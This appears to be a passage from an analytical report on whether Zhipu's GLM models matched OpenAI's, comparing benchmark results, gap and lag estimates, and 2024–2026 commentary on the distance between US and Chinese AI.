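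Voters on LMSYS's site liked the original GPT-4 almost as much as GPT-4 Turbo, even though Turbo was much better at competition mathematics. They liked the June update to GPT-4 noticeably less. LMSYS wasn't sure why. The visitors or their requests might have changed over the summer, or the original might have benefited from never facing the newer models. LMSYS put the original back on the site to find out, and after 1,000 new votes it was still doing well.

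These ratings predate GLM-4. A rating for GLM-4 (0116) isn't easy to find, though later leaderboards may contain one. If voters had liked GLM-4 as much as GPT-4 (0613), it would have won about 41% of its contests with GPT-4 Turbo. Even a good rating would have been weak evidence of its ability in Chinese because, according to Xu and colleagues, Chatbot Arena was designed for English users.

### Where the tests agree and differ

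The testers disagree about which Chinese model was best. In January, toyama nao chose GLM-4. SuperBench had Ernie slightly ahead in March, and by April Baichuan3 was also near the top of SuperCLUE. The order depended on the month and the questions, so the results show only that GLM-4 was one of the top few Chinese models.

Chen and toyama nao also disagree about reasoning. Chen thought Chinese models had a long way to go, while toyama nao found GLM-4 close to GPT-4. Python may explain part of the difference, and so may the baseline, since Chen compared the models with GPT-4 Turbo. The evidence for Chen's view is stronger, because toyama nao's test had only 17 questions and GLM-4 was also far behind GPT-4 Turbo on MATH.

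The findings on language and coding are more consistent. Chen considered Chinese models close to GPT-4 Turbo in language, and Chinese comprehension was one of GLM-4's strengths in SuperBench. Coding was one of its weaknesses, and SenseChat V5 was far behind GPT-4 in coding even as it overtook GPT-4 Turbo in SuperCLUE's total score. These coding results are another reason to doubt GLM-4's apparent lead over GPT-4 on HumanEval.

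## What the claim said about the gap between US and Chinese AI

GLM-4 showed that a Chinese company could get close to GPT-4's level about ten months after OpenAI released GPT-4. It didn't show that Chinese AI had caught up, because OpenAI had already released GPT-4 Turbo. Chinese models were still behind American ones in late 2026. Estimates that combine many tests put them roughly four to seven months behind, while the gap in scores on individual tests ranges from small to very large.

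### Gap and lag

The capability gap is the difference in score between the best US model and the best Chinese model at a given time. The lag is the time a Chinese model takes to reach a level of performance after a US model has reached it.

Suppose that GLM-4 stands for the best Chinese model of January 2024 and GPT-4 Turbo (1106) for the best American one. The gap was then 3.2 points on MMLU and 16.4 on MATH, and it averaged 8.7 over the six tests in Zhipu's later comparison. The lag is harder to pin down, because it depends on which model counts as having reached which level:

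| Zhipu's model | OpenAI model it counts as matching | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4 (0116) | GPT-4 (0314) | 10 months |
| GLM-4 (0520) | GPT-4 (0314) | 14 months |
| GLM-4 (0520) | GPT-4 Turbo (1106) | 6 months |

The ten-month figure is right only if "approaching" GPT-4 counts as reaching it. A stricter comparison would use GLM-4 (0520), which beat the original GPT-4 on five of the six tests. By the time it came out, OpenAI had released three versions of GPT-4 Turbo and, a week earlier, GPT-4o. The six-month figure in the last row understates Zhipu's lag, since GLM-4 (0520) was still slightly behind the November Turbo on all six tests. Tang nevertheless claimed in the 2024 talk *GLM* that the two models performed equally well in areas including mathematics, code and safety.

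These are Zhipu's lags. If another Chinese company matched GPT-4 first, China's lag was shorter.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) distinguishes backward-looking lags, meaning how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, from forward-looking lags, meaning how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. Zhipu's launch was evidence only about the backward-looking lag. A forward-looking lag is a forecast, and the January scores were not enough to predict when Zhipu would match GPT-4 Turbo or the models OpenAI was training at the time.

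A shorter lag doesn't always mean a smaller gap. Roughly,

gap ≈ lag × pace of US progress

so a country that stays exactly ten months behind will fall further behind in points whenever US progress speeds up.

### What people said in 2024

Maginative's launch report used "near parity" to paraphrase Zhipu's claim, and it describes no test of the model by the site. The report also made the harshest criticism of the launch, suggesting that Zhipu's strategy might simply be to "reproduce OpenAI's work and capture China's massive AI market", and that the company would need new capabilities of its own to stop looking like a copycat. It granted that cloning OpenAI's work would get advanced AI to Chinese users faster than starting from nothing.

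The accusation that Zhipu copied OpenAI fits its products better than its model. Zhipu had its own version of custom GPTs about ten weeks after OpenAI announced them, but it took ten months to get near GPT-4. Anyone could see how custom GPTs worked by opening ChatGPT, whereas OpenAI kept the details of GPT-4's training secret. Copying the products is therefore weak evidence of how close the models were.

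Jeffrey Ding was more sceptical of Chinese models. Ding concluded in ChinAI, based on SuperCLUE's April 2024 results, that a "significant gap" remained between GPT-4 Turbo and models from China's top companies, even for requests in Chinese. This matters for Zhipu's claim because GLM-4 looked strongest in Chinese. But Ding's evidence was GPT-4 Turbo's 4-point lead over Ernie Bot and Baichuan3, and GLM-4 appears only in a list of leading Chinese models.

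Tang, Zhipu's co-founder, also conceded on a slide in the 2024 talk that the arrival of ChatGPT and GPT-4 had revealed a "generational gap" (代差) in "our" research on large models. The same talk puts GLM-4 (0520) level with GPT-4 Turbo. The two statements are compatible, because a team can match a rival's scores and still be behind in research if the rival keeps being first to show what is possible.

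Executives gave longer estimates. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, said in April 2024 that China was possibly two years behind the leading US companies, and in May Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, put the US lead at two to three years. Both meant Chinese AI in general. With a two-year lag, China would have matched GPT-4 in March 2025, ten months after GLM-4 (0520) came out. As estimates of how long China took to match earlier US models, both were too long, at least on benchmarks.

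SenseTime went further than Zhipu in April 2024 by publicising the SuperCLUE result that put its SenseChat V5 narrowly ahead of GPT-4 Turbo (0125). Zhipu's claim was one of many like it. According to *中國評測機構宣稱中國大模型已正式超越 GPT-4 Turbo,中文表現更好*, most Chinese companies had until April only advertised that they were close to catching GPT-4.

SenseTime's claim has some of the same weaknesses as Zhipu's. Its model led by 0.9 points, about as much as chance in the choice of questions could produce, and the questions were all in simplified Chinese. SenseTime also said its model matched GPT-4 Turbo in code, although it scored far below GPT-4 Turbo on code in SuperCLUE. The baseline was again an older model, since OpenAI had released a new GPT-4 Turbo on 9 April. But an outside group ran the test, which made SenseTime's case stronger than Zhipu's in that respect.

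Of these sources, only Maginative and Tang discuss GLM-4 in any detail. None of the sources shows that the launch changed anyone's view of the gap between US and Chinese AI.

### The Entity List

The US Commerce Department added Zhipu to its Entity List in January 2025, a year after the launch. American companies need a licence to supply a listed company with technology that falls under US export rules. The department said Zhipu was helping to modernise China's military by developing and integrating advanced AI research. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis. The department didn't mention GLM-4 or its scores in its stated reason, so the listing isn't evidence that US officials believed the 2024 claim.

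Hugging Face's *GLM-5* (2026), an article on a later Zhipu model, links the listing to a ban on buying Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. The listing can't have been the only obstacle, because US rules had restricted sales of the H100 to all Chinese companies since 2022. The article also cites a Reuters report that Zhipu trained GLM-5 entirely on Huawei's chips, though the company hadn't confirmed this.

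### Zhipu's models in 2026

Zhipu released GLM-5 on 11 February 2026. It has 744 billion parameters, uses 40 billion of them for each token, and has weights that anyone can download. Zhipu reported that the model solved 77.8% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. That beat Google's Gemini 3 Pro (76.2%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (75.4%) but trailed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (80.9%). Hugging Face noted that Zhipu left out the newer Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. As with GLM-4 two years earlier, the company was comparing its model with its rivals' previous ones.

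On LMArena, an outside leaderboard that succeeded Chatbot Arena, GLM-5 ranked first among open models and eleventh overall, with a rating of 1452. Some early users found that it carried out tasks well but was less aware of the wider situation than Claude.

GLM-5.2 followed in June and was a much bigger success. The testing firm Artificial Analysis, in *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026), gave it 51 points on its Intelligence Index, which averages results from several benchmarks. GLM-5.1, a model of the same size, scored 11 points lower, and the next-best open models scored 7 points lower. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on GDPval-AA, a test of professional tasks. Shen (2026), in *China’s Zhipu AI sparks new ‘DeepSeek moment’ with cost-effective coding model*, described it as the first Chinese model to reach the global top three on a major benchmark.

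Claims of parity returned with GLM-5.2. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Model GLM-5.2 Poses Challenge to Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who had earlier stressed the US lead, said the model was on a par with OpenAI's and Anthropic's. The article isn't very reliable, since it calls two of GLM-5.2's Chinese competitors American.

Zhipu released its newest model, GLM-5.4, to subscribers of its coding service on 23 November 2026. It can read images and has a context window of one million tokens. The Beijing News reporter 罗 (2026), in *智谱发布GLM-5.4，瞄准泛AI编程领域* ("Zhipu releases GLM-5.4, aiming at AI programming in the broad sense"), explains that the model runs the same layers several times, so it can reason more deeply without more parameters. Zhipu says this puts it on the level of a model with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. As with "approaching GPT-4",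 the meaning of that comparison depends on which model the company has in mind.

TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026) noted on the day of the release that the company hadn't published benchmark results for GLM-5.4. A week later, 雷峰网's *实测GLM-5.4* ("Hands-on with GLM-5.4") compared the model with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on creative programming. The reviewers preferred GLM-5.4 for a night-time city scene, the controls of a game and video effects. These preferences don't measure the gap, so GLM-5.3, released in August, is a better guide to Zhipu's position. 吕 (2026), in *智谱GLM-5.4上线，3万亿参数新模型有望下月推出* ("GLM-5.4 goes online; new 3-trillion-parameter model expected next month"), reports that Zhipu's management planned to launch an even larger model, GLM-5.5, in December.

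### How far behind China was in 2026

The smallest estimates of the gap between US and Chinese AI are percentages. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, put the best US model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg's research arm put the gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and 10% to 15% over the year before. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3%.

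A gap of 6% is the same kind of number as "94% of GPT-4" and has the same problems. Stanford's figure may be worse, because earlier editions of the Index calculated the gap from Chatbot Arena ratings, for which percentages are meaningless. The 2025 edition put the gap at 9.3% in January 2024, the month GLM-4 launched, and 1.7% in February 2025.

If the 2026 edition used the same method, a 2.7% lead is about 40 points on a top rating of about 1,500, so voters would prefer the US model 56% of the time. In January 2024 they would have preferred it about 64% of the time. China got closer by this measure, but all of the improvement came before February 2025.

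Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates the lag instead. Its Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks by assuming that a model's score on each depends on the model's capability and on the benchmark's difficulty:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

The slope is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI picks the values that best fit all the known scores, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks without deciding by hand how much each benchmark should count.

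By this index, every leading model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with lags ranging from four to 14 months. The longest lag equals the time from GPT-4 to GLM-4 (0520), though that may be a coincidence. GPT-4 (0314) scores 125.8, with an uncertainty range of 118.6 to 130.4, so even this index can't establish the exact month when a Chinese model matched it.

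The index also shows how a lag in months can shrink while the gap in points grows. Between GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro, which came out in November 2025, the top score rose by about 10.5 points a year, or about 6 points in seven months. Since January 2026, Epoch AI has found the best open-weight models only four months but 8 points behind the best closed ones. The comparison is rough because it switches from countries to open-weight and closed models, though Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models.

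The estimated lag also depends on the index used. scaling01 estimated that Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot announced in July 2026, was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the US frontier on Artificial Analysis's index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's. scaling01 trusts the longer estimate more because Artificial Analysis gives a lot of weight to short programming and agent tasks, which developers can train for directly. However, the Epoch score was scaling01's own preliminary calculation from a handful of benchmarks.

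scaling01's trend lines project an even longer lag. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and the trend lines have Chinese models reaching its level in March 2027. That 11-month lag is about the same as the one between GPT-4 and GLM-4. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview since February, so lags counted from release dates understate the American lead.

GLM-5.3's results are the best reason to distrust any single measure. In Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max)*, the model scores 60 on version 4.1.1 of the index and ranks eighth of 181. On version 5, which Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced in October, it scores 32, or 55% of Claude Opus 5.5's leading score of 58. Even Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest of Anthropic's current models in the ranking, scores 36.

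Artificial Analysis had replaced several of the tests, and 60% of the new index uses private questions or answers that developers can't see. The lead of US models over the best open-weight model grew from 3 points on version 4.3 to 12 on the new index, as would be expected if Chinese developers had tuned their models to public tests. But the new tasks are also harder, and hard tasks can reveal differences that easy ones hide. On a set of scientific research tasks, most open-weight models scored under 10%, while GPT-6 Astra scored 63%. The best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, although Moonshot hadn't yet released its weights. It still scored highest of all models on one test of work in a computer terminal.

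On 10 January 2026, Tang had told a Beijing summit that "our gap might still be widening" (translated in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, 2026). He said that open-source releases made Chinese developers feel good, but that most American models were closed and the gap hadn't narrowed as they had imagined. Zhipu's shares had begun trading two days earlier, which gave him reason to say the opposite. The October results support him on the gap in points, but Epoch AI's figures suggest that the lag has become shorter.

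Other speakers at the summit explained why China keeps following the US. Lin Junyang of Alibaba estimated that the US had 10 to 100 times as much computing power. He said American labs used a huge amount of it for research on next-generation models, while Alibaba needed most of its own to serve existing customers. Yao Shunyu of Tencent thought Chinese teams could work out almost anything within months once somebody had proved it possible, but that too few would take on unsolved problems. Zhipu had the easier task with GLM-4, because OpenAI had already shown that a model like GPT-4 was possible.
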